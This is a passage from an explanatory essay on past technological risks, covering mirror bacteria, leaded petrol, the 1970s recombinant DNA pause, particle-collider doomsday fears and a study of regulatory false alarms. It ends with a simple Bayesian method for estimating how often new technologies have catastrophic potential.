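Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right gloves, are mirror images and can't be turned into each other by rotation. Chemists call this property chirality. Louis Pasteur discovered it in the late 1840s, when he noticed that some crystals from wine sediment were mirror images of the others.

The two versions of a molecule behave identically except when they interact with something that is itself handed. The compound carvone smells of spearmint in one form and caraway in the other. Mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because our enzymes can't process it. Living things mostly use only one version of each kind of molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars.

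A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. On its own, it should work as well as an ordinary bacterium, just as left-handed scissors cut as well as right-handed ones. It could only come from a laboratory, because existing life evolves in small steps and can't flip all of a cell's molecules at once.

### Why immune systems and predators might fail

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, using sensors that are also handed and might not fit the mirror versions. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that he changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies are made. If the first sensors detect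 nothing, the body may not respond in time, or at all.

This has some experimental support. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article that made the danger widely known, cites experiments on mirror proteins. Enzymes did not easily cut these proteins into the fragments that immune cells detect, and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

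Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, even without being adapted to people. Other animals and plants also rely on immune sensors that depend on molecular handedness, so a mirror bacterium might infect a much wider range of species than natural pathogens do.

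Outside the body, predators keep bacteria in check. They include phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and single-celled organisms that eat them. Phages could not infect a mirror cell, and an organism that swallowed one might be unable to digest it. Mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness. The population would grow as long as cells divided faster than they died. A population that doubled every ten days and lost almost no cells would increase about a thousandfold in 100 days (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while natural bacteria that divided every day but lost as many cells as they gained would not increase.

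### How its supporters changed their minds

In 1992, chemists at Purdue University warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up, because researchers had only just made the first mirror protein and a whole mirror organism seemed very far off.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool, and recalled that the group included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. That year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror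 biology.

Some researchers hoped that mirror cells would manufacture drugs. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, said the other motivation was "just that it's a challenge" (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, Harvard Magazine, 2025).

The renewed warning came from outside this group. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to investigate several potentially catastrophic biological risks. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised these fears with ecologists and immunologists he trusted, and none could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group, including Adamala and Szostak, tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's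 existence.

Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that her change of mind was "very gradual". In a letter in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology), she explains that she had been working on one small part of a large problem and was not equipped to consider what mirror cells might do to ecosystems or health. She missed the danger even though she also worked on biosafety. She thinks the episode shows that science can regulate itself, but also that the researchers were lucky.

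Mirror life is mixed evidence for the weak form of the uniqueness claim. Scientists warned of the danger early, but the first warning had little effect for about thirty years. The people closest to the work overlooked the problem until someone with funding to look for catastrophic risks asked them about it.

### What the 38 authors concluded

Adamala and 37 co-authors published their article in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and several people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical of the hazard at first.

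They expect mirror bacteria to evade many immune defences and many predators. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, an invasive microbe that lethally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They think even a less versatile one could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

They also doubt that anyone could reverse its spread. Doctors might develop new drugs for human patients, but nobody could treat every crop, forest and wild animal. A laboratory could make its bacteria depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, but that safeguard might fail through error or evolution, and someone else might later remove it.

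The article calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gives no probability, death toll or timetable. Michael Kay, one of the authors, said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The missing timetable matters for the 10% threshold because a slow-growing microbe might take more than a decade to spread around the world. The scale of the worst case, however, is far beyond the threshold. If the article is right about the biology, mirror bacteria would very likely have catastrophic potential.

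"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommends that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to fund attempts. It calls for no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which can make drugs last longer because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can produce these molecules without mirror bacteria, so the paper argues that people would lose little by never making the bacteria.

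### Whether mirror bacteria would thrive

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, is probably the best-informed critic. Zhu (2025) argues in a *Nature* comment, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, that a living mirror cell is well beyond present science and that restricting funding for useful research because of it would be premature. He compares such restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He adds that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium, the same reasoning would require precautions throughout chemistry, physics and computer science. But unlike most distant possibilities, mirror life has a specific mechanism for global harm, and people who had wanted to create it have warned against it.

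Zhu's biological objection is harder to answer. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness in nature is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. Immune systems already deal with both forms, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than isolated mirror proteins do, though nobody knows how much stronger.

Zhu and the 38 authors agree on more than his title suggests. He supports a ban on creating anything that could endanger health or the environment, and he belongs to a group of more than a dozen researchers who have promised to help prevent it. They disagree about some complex mirror-image components, which he wants for drug discovery and several of the 38 consider too close to a living cell. Zhu would use an earlier scientific advance as a checkpoint and tighten the rules as knowledge grows. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation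 of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject that approach. They see few reliable warning signs and fear that containment might already be impossible by the time an experiment succeeded.

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would do well in the wild. He says people would fare "not very well" in a world where every molecule was reversed, because we couldn't use the food. Mirror bacteria would have the same problem here, and would also face fierce competition from natural microbes. Speakers at a National Academies workshop made the related point that biologists mostly study surviving organisms, though the fossil record is full of extinct ones.

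This is a good reason to expect the first mirror bacterium to struggle, but a weaker reason to expect the same of every later one, since researchers could make hardier versions. The outcome depends on whether freedom from predators would outweigh the shortage of food, and so far both sides are mostly arguing from general principles.

One expert interviewed in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is an argument about timing, and it would have applied equally to the atomic bomb in 1933. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says more carefully in the same article that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside very controlled conditions.

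Critics also question the priorities of those raising the alarm. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology and security, told Zadeh that the doomsday scenario distracts from measurable biological threats. Coefficient Giving, which paid for Esvelt's early research, is sympathetic to a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely dangers if they threaten future generations. It also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that organises much of the discussion and sponsored the National Academies workshop. Coefficient Giving's involvement is a reason to want independent checks, though Zhu also has a stake, because some proposed limits would affect his research.

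Few such checks exist. A German government advisory committee on biological safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings. The World Health Organization (WHO) and RAND have also expressed concern, but they rely heavily on the same 2024 analysis, so their agreement adds little evidence about the biology. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test immune evasion next, which they could do with mirror molecules, without making anything alive.

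### Promises, recommendations and one binding rule

The scientists who issued the warning and their supporters spent 2025 trying to turn it into policy. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. A meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought further support. In September, scientists met in Manchester to discuss which research should be off limits. But a few weeks later, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that the limits were still unclear.

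The National Academies workshop took place in Washington at the end of that month. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record participants' opinions and contain no official findings. One speaker wanted clear stopping points at which scientists would weigh the evidence before going further. Another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Several emphasised how much is still unknown.

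International bodies have been more definite, though they can only advise. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few benefits of mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

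| Body | Position | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary worldwide moratorium | Recommendation |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Clear limits well before mirror life becomes feasible | Advice |
| WHO | Governments and institutions should assess such work in advance | Guidance |
| Sloan Foundation and several other American funders | No money for research aimed at creating mirror life | Voluntary, covers their own grants |
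| UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder | Mirror biology is a topic with potential for misuse | Guidance |
| US government | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Binding on federal agencies and the researchers they fund |

Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (31 July 2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses. This was slightly out of date, because the American rule was then eleven days old, but that rule is a footnote about federal grants, not a full policy. None of the measures in the table would make it illegal to create mirror life with private money. The Biological Weapons Convention presumably covers a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one made for medicine.

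Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She would rely on funders and academic publishers to enforce it, since scientists can't build careers without them. She pointed out that a burst of papers appeared as soon as the American government lifted its pause on pathogen research in 2017, as if the work had continued in the background.

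Voluntary restraint may still achieve more here than it usually does. Cuéllar and colleagues know of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, and they estimate that a concerted effort would cost $500 million to $1 billion. A RAND scientist argues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* that people who want to cause a catastrophe would need legitimate laboratories to do the foundational research first, and that those laboratories should therefore stop well short of creating a living cell, even if that means giving up some useful science. Restraint will offer less protection if the cost falls, as the UN board expects, and it would not stop a wealthy state.

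Kalra and colleagues at RAND therefore want the United States to start with China and other scientific powers, share its research and risk assessments openly, and commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. During the Cold War, both superpowers did the opposite with nuclear weapons. The proposal makes sense if a mirror bacterium would be useless as a weapon because it would eventually infect the country that released it, but the team worries that some government might believe it could control one.

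### Why it does not count as a confirmed near miss

Stopping work on mirror bacteria required unusually little sacrifice because the field had no customers, no factories and only a few researchers, most of whom had other projects to turn to. By contrast, chemists who warned about CFCs were challenging an industry worth billions of dollars, and governments that gave up nuclear weapons would have given up a military advantage. The case shows that people can recognise a possible catastrophe at least a decade ahead and hold back, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so with a technology that many people already profit from.

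Mirror life has not come close to causing harm, and the harm itself is a prediction, so it is not a confirmed near miss. The only conclusive test would be to create the organism, which the 38 authors want to prevent, so if the restraint lasts, nobody may ever find out whether it was necessary. Experiments with mirror molecules could still change how likely the harm seems. If human immune cells recognised these molecules well, mirror life would begin to look like a false alarm.

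## Cases that may not count: slow harms and false alarms

Leaded petrol probably killed millions of people, but over decades, and it never came close to killing a tenth of humanity. In the 1970s biologists feared that genetically altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, but this didn't happen. Both cases weaken the argument that humanity keeps narrowly escaping catastrophe, and counting only the near misses would overstate the danger. Leaded petrol suggests that people can handle a hazard very badly and still stay far below the threshold, and the fear about bacteria suggests that well-informed people can raise false alarms.

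### How lead got into petrol and stayed there

Thomas Midgley, who later led the search that produced CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a 2013 history by Needleman and Gee for the European Environment Agency, takes its title from a physician in Nero's army. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the companies about the risk, Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

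In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The companies blamed careless workers and said the public faced no risk. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

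The conference lasted less than seven hours. A committee then spent seven months on a study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. Its members knew this proved little, and warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. They urged the government to pay for more research, but it never did. For the next 40 years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all the studies of it.

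Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory these companies funded, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that its presence in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that everyone in the plant breathed the fumes, so he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. He found lead in them too and drew the same conclusion. His comparisons required people whom industry had not contaminated, and by then there may not have been any.

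Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30% alcohol and praised the blend, although he thought alcohol from farm waste would be expensive. Once his employers had invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed.

### Patterson's contaminated samples

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to know the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of different lead isotopes in a rock show how long ago it formed. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He took extraordinary care to keep it out and arrived at about 4.5 billion years, which geologists still accept.

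Patterson wanted to know where the contamination came from, and went on to measure lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 article, he pointed out Kehoe's basic mistake of treating the usual amount of lead as the natural amount. Kehoe reviewed the article and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

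Like Lovelock with CFCs, Patterson found a worldwide pollutant by chance while measuring something for another purpose. But chance mattered less here, because Henderson and others had described the danger forty years earlier. The field had lacked a researcher whose funding didn't come from the industry.

Leaded petrol was phased out to protect catalytic converters as well as health. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit new cars with the converters to meet the Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The US Environmental Protection Agency also proposed limits on health grounds in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would publicly support it. The industry sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976. By 1980 American refineries were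 using half as much lead as in 1976, and the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37%. Other countries took much longer. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference.

### Lost intelligence and early deaths

Needleman also took part in the history he co-wrote. His 1979 study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children linked it to a loss of about 5 IQ points. A drop of that size in the average, which the industry called small, has a large effect at the extremes. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If everyone loses 5 points, the share below 70 rises to 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to 1%.

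McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that over 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as small children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points as of 2015, or about 2.6 per person. They looked mostly at lead from petrol, according to the medical news site MDedge. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's population had enough lead in their blood to trigger action by today's standards.

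Researchers can't ethically expose children to lead, so these estimates come from comparing people who happened to have more or less exposure. Poverty can distort these comparisons, because it affects test scores and poorer families tend to live in older houses and nearer to factories. Researchers have partly dealt with this by studying accidents and changes in the law that altered exposure for reasons unrelated to income. The Center for Global Development's blog post *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* counts eleven such studies of test scores, so the effect on intelligence is fairly well established.

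It finds only two for heart disease or deaths among the elderly, and estimates of deaths differ much more. The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 850,000 deaths in 2019 to lead, but this figure includes only deaths from heart disease that lead causes by raising blood pressure (WYSO, 2023). The economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana think that lead damages the heart mostly in other ways, and put the toll at 5.5 million. A more basic problem is that many countries have no measurements of lead in people's blood (MDedge, *Lead exposure still global health burden*).

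The larger figure is based on the assumption that people with the average blood lead of a poor or middle-income country are about 50% more likely to die of heart disease than people with no lead in their blood, with a plausible range of 10% to 90%. The Center for Global Development checked this against a study of American racetracks, where cars burned leaded petrol until 2007. Racing there seems to have raised average blood lead by about 0.1 micrograms per decilitre and caused 37 extra deaths from heart disease per 100,000 older people, on top of the usual 1,845 or so. If the effect grows in proportion, an increase of 5 micrograms would cause 1,850 extra deaths per 100,000 and double the risk. That supports the higher estimate, but it applies the racetrack result to an increase in blood lead 50 times larger than the one studied. The Center calls 5.5 million "big, but not implausible", which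 seems about right.

Both totals include lead from batteries, paint, pottery and other sources. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol alone prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

### Whether a toll spread over decades counts

Even 5.5 million deaths a year is about a fifteenth of the rate that would meet the 10% threshold. If lead had killed people for fifty years at a rate between the two estimates, it would have killed between 43 million and 275 million people, which could exceed the toll of the 1918 influenza. Lead would still not be a global catastrophe as defined here, because those deaths would make up a small share of all deaths in any one decade.

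The threshold has a time limit because it is meant to identify events that could overwhelm a society's ability to recover. During the worst decades of leaded petrol, the world's population roughly doubled, and few people noticed that anything was wrong. The time limit would be arbitrary for judging how bad leaded petrol was, since an early death from heart disease counts as much as a death in a war.

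It is also hard to imagine leaded petrol doing much more harm than it did. Doses high enough to kill quickly also cause hallucinations and convulsions, which officials notice, as they did in New Jersey. The additive stayed in use because the dose on an ordinary street was too low to cause obvious symptoms. Leaded petrol therefore had no catastrophic potential and is not a counterexample to the strong form of the uniqueness claim.

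This history is evidence against the weak form, which relies on ordinary science and regulation. Lead was one of the oldest known poisons, experts had identified the hazard before the product was in general use, and a substitute existed, yet the United States took half a century to begin removing the lead. If a substance could kill a tenth of humanity and its makers controlled the research in the same way, even an early warning might achieve nothing.

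Fossil fuels are harder to classify. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, so this danger was never hidden the way the danger of CFCs was. Estimates of the deaths caused by smoke from coal, oil and gas range from about 1 million to more than 8 million a year, depending on the method. Like the deaths from lead, these fall far short of the threshold.

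Warming could in principle do more. Under current policies, the planet would probably warm by somewhat under 3 °C by 2100, and most researchers do not expect that to kill a tenth of humanity within any decade. A few worry that harvests could fail in several major farming regions at once, or that the climate could prove much more sensitive than the central estimates. If people burned most of the remaining coal, oil and gas, the planet could eventually warm by more than 6 °C. Nobody can reliably estimate how many people such warming would kill, because the number depends on trade, migration and war as well as on crops.

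Fossil fuels may therefore have catastrophic potential, and they challenge the strong form more seriously than lead does. But they are not a near-miss technology, because people recognised the danger early and the outcome is still uncertain.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of work until they understood the hazards better, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

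About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to postpone a few experiments and resume most of the research, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. For the riskier work, they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

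The fears soon faded. Specialists in infectious disease, who had played little part at first, pointed out that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* does poorly in the human gut and that turning it into an epidemic germ would take far more than one added gene. Experiments with a mouse virus showed that its DNA was much less infectious inside these bacteria than in the virus itself. The government began to relax the rules in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

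No experiment of this kind is known to have started an epidemic, even after the rules were relaxed and thousands of laboratories began doing this work routinely. The precautions are therefore unlikely to explain why nothing went wrong, and the hazard that biologists feared in 1974 was almost certainly absent or tiny. The false alarm did little harm, since the voluntary pause lasted about seven months and diabetics were using insulin from altered bacteria by 1982.

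The fears about those experiments were mistaken, but some fears about what genetic engineering might lead to were justified. The Soviet Union later used the same science in its secret weapons programme, and the Australian mousepox experiment produced a deadlier virus by accident. The organisers at Asilomar had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, along with most ethical questions.

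In February 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, about 300 people met at the same site to discuss pathogen research, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. Admirers of the 1975 meeting still consider it the best example of scientists restraining themselves. Critics think it reduced a public question to a technical one about containment, and that the scientists kept the decision for themselves. Some also doubted that anyone could repeat it. Most of the biologists of 1975 worked for universities and had no product to sell, whereas many of their successors have companies, patents and competitors abroad. Berg made much the same point in 2008.

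The 1970s case offers some comfort to sceptics of the mirror life warnings. In both cases, leading biologists warned about their own field before anything had gone wrong, and the 1970s group turned out to be mistaken. But infection specialists reassured the geneticists in the 1970s, whereas the immunologists and ecologists who examined mirror life became more worried.

### Particle accelerators and the end of the world

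Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, followed with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Both machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that this could destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

- Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.
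- The collisions might create strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the nuclei around them into more of the same.
- They might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet.

The main reply to fears about particle colliders is the cosmic-ray argument. Particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the results.

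This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so whatever it creates flies off at great speed and may pass through the Moon harmlessly, whereas two beams in a collider meet head-on and the products can be almost at rest. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and those stars would explode. From the number of exploding stars, Dar's team calculated that RHIC had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous strangelet.

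Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, three philosophers at Oxford, argued that nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and his colleagues support the guess of a one in a thousand chance of error with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they checked all of them as closely as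 the top journals do. Dar's calculation had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give the whole a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

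In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a layered argument that tiny black holes would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped some of them long ago and would not have survived if they were dangerous. If that is wrong too, the black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer is needed only if the one before it fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure.

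Even so, Ord and his colleagues thought the LHC needed more analysis before it started. They supposed that the most society would accept was 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

This is the weakest part of their paper. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and the one real mistake anybody found led to a lower estimate of the risk. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of 0.15%, the expected number of deaths would be less than one. The three philosophers admit that nobody knows which figure is better. They also answer the objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They point out that there is no plausible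 way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more suspect than holding on to it.

The accelerator scare was very probably a false alarm, like the wartime worry about igniting the atmosphere. The evidence about accelerators comes from astronomy. The LHC has also run for years without destroying the Earth, but that adds little, because no one would have survived to observe the other outcome.

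### Four false alarms out of 88

If most alarms were false, a new warning would deserve less attention. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are. They searched the literature, interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting on an imaginary risk.

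They called a case a false positive only if it passed two tests. Regulators must have done something about the suspected risk, such as imposing a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must also have shown with "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and read the individual studies only if there were no reviews. Their list of cases gives these totals:

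| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

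The list came from the complaints of critics. They had counted ozone loss and global warming among the imaginary risks, but Hansen and Tickner classed both as real.

Of the four genuine cases, only swine flu involved a feared catastrophe. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the 1918 strain, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have avoided most of the harm, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

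The other three cases were smaller. American regulators required a warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a process that does not seem to happen in people. They also delayed food irradiation for about twenty years, and in 1971 they encouraged farmers to plant extra maize to offset losses from a crop disease, which did much less damage than expected.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced, and that even these four had some benefits, such as better disease surveillance. The dispute over supersonic aircraft would have supported their argument, because it led to funding for much of the chemistry behind the discovery about CFCs.

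The count first appeared in a journal article in 2007. The same year, the risk analyst Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that it labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as if they were measurements. The count also makes it harder to classify a risk as false than as real, because a false alarm requires strong evidence that there was no danger, which is hard to get for any substance. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

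The share of false alarms in their totals depends heavily on which cases are counted. Four out of 88 is under 5%. Among only the cases they considered settled, 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, the share is 12.5%. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, it would be 41% of the full 88. At least one of those now looks more likely to be harmless, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. The MMR scare was also false in the ordinary sense of the word, and they leave it out only because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

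The report's publisher, the European Environment Agency, also has a position. *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same report, describes the opponents of precaution as mainly vested interests and scientists too attached to conventional thinking. But the critics of regulation who supplied most of the 88 cases had good reason to pick the most embarrassing ones they could find. So many of their examples were real risks or unsettled that it does suggest they exaggerated.

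The review is much less useful for judging fears of a global catastrophe. Most of the 88 cases concern things like hair dye, food additives and local pollution, which could not have killed a tenth of humanity even if the alarms had been true. Recombinant DNA research and particle accelerators, the best-known false alarms about a danger on that scale, are not on the list.

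## How to count the cases

A count of past technologies can give a probability that the next one will be dangerous, but dividing the number of dangerous cases by the total works badly when the total is small. If none of five past technologies were dangerous, the result would be a probability of exactly zero, and five cases are too few to justify that much confidence.

Statisticians get round this with a prior, which describes what they believe before they look at the record. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, also known as Beta(0.5, 0.5). It allows any rate between 0 and 100%, with more weight near the two ends than in the middle. In practice it has the same effect as having already seen half a dangerous case and half a harmless one. After *k* dangerous cases among *n*, the estimate for the next case is

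(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

With no record at all, this gives 50%.

### Ten technologies or a hundred

A list of ten technologies that have worried people might consist of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, pathogen enhancement, CFCs, fossil fuels, leaded petrol, nuclear power, supersonic airliners, recombinant DNA and particle accelerators. If only nuclear weapons had catastrophic potential, the chance that the next such technology has it is 1.5/11, or 13.6%. If pathogen enhancement, CFCs and fossil fuels had it too, the chance is 4.5/11, or 40.9%. Adding 90 harmless technologies to the list lowers these figures to 1.5% and 4.5%.

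| Technologies on the list | Only nuclear weapons had the potential | Three others had it too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Counting the three extra cases triples the estimate, while using the longer list divides it by about nine. So the estimates of two people who agree about CFCs and pathogens but use different lists can differ more than those of two people who disagree about them but use the same list. Someone who is unsure about the disputed cases can count them as fractions. If each of the three has a one in three chance of belonging, together they add one case, and the estimate for the list of ten is 2.5/11, or 22.7%.

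Freitas-Groff's estimates show the same effect. He estimates that 19.5% of inventions that looked capable of fundamentally altering the world did so, compared with 1.4% of historic inventions in general.

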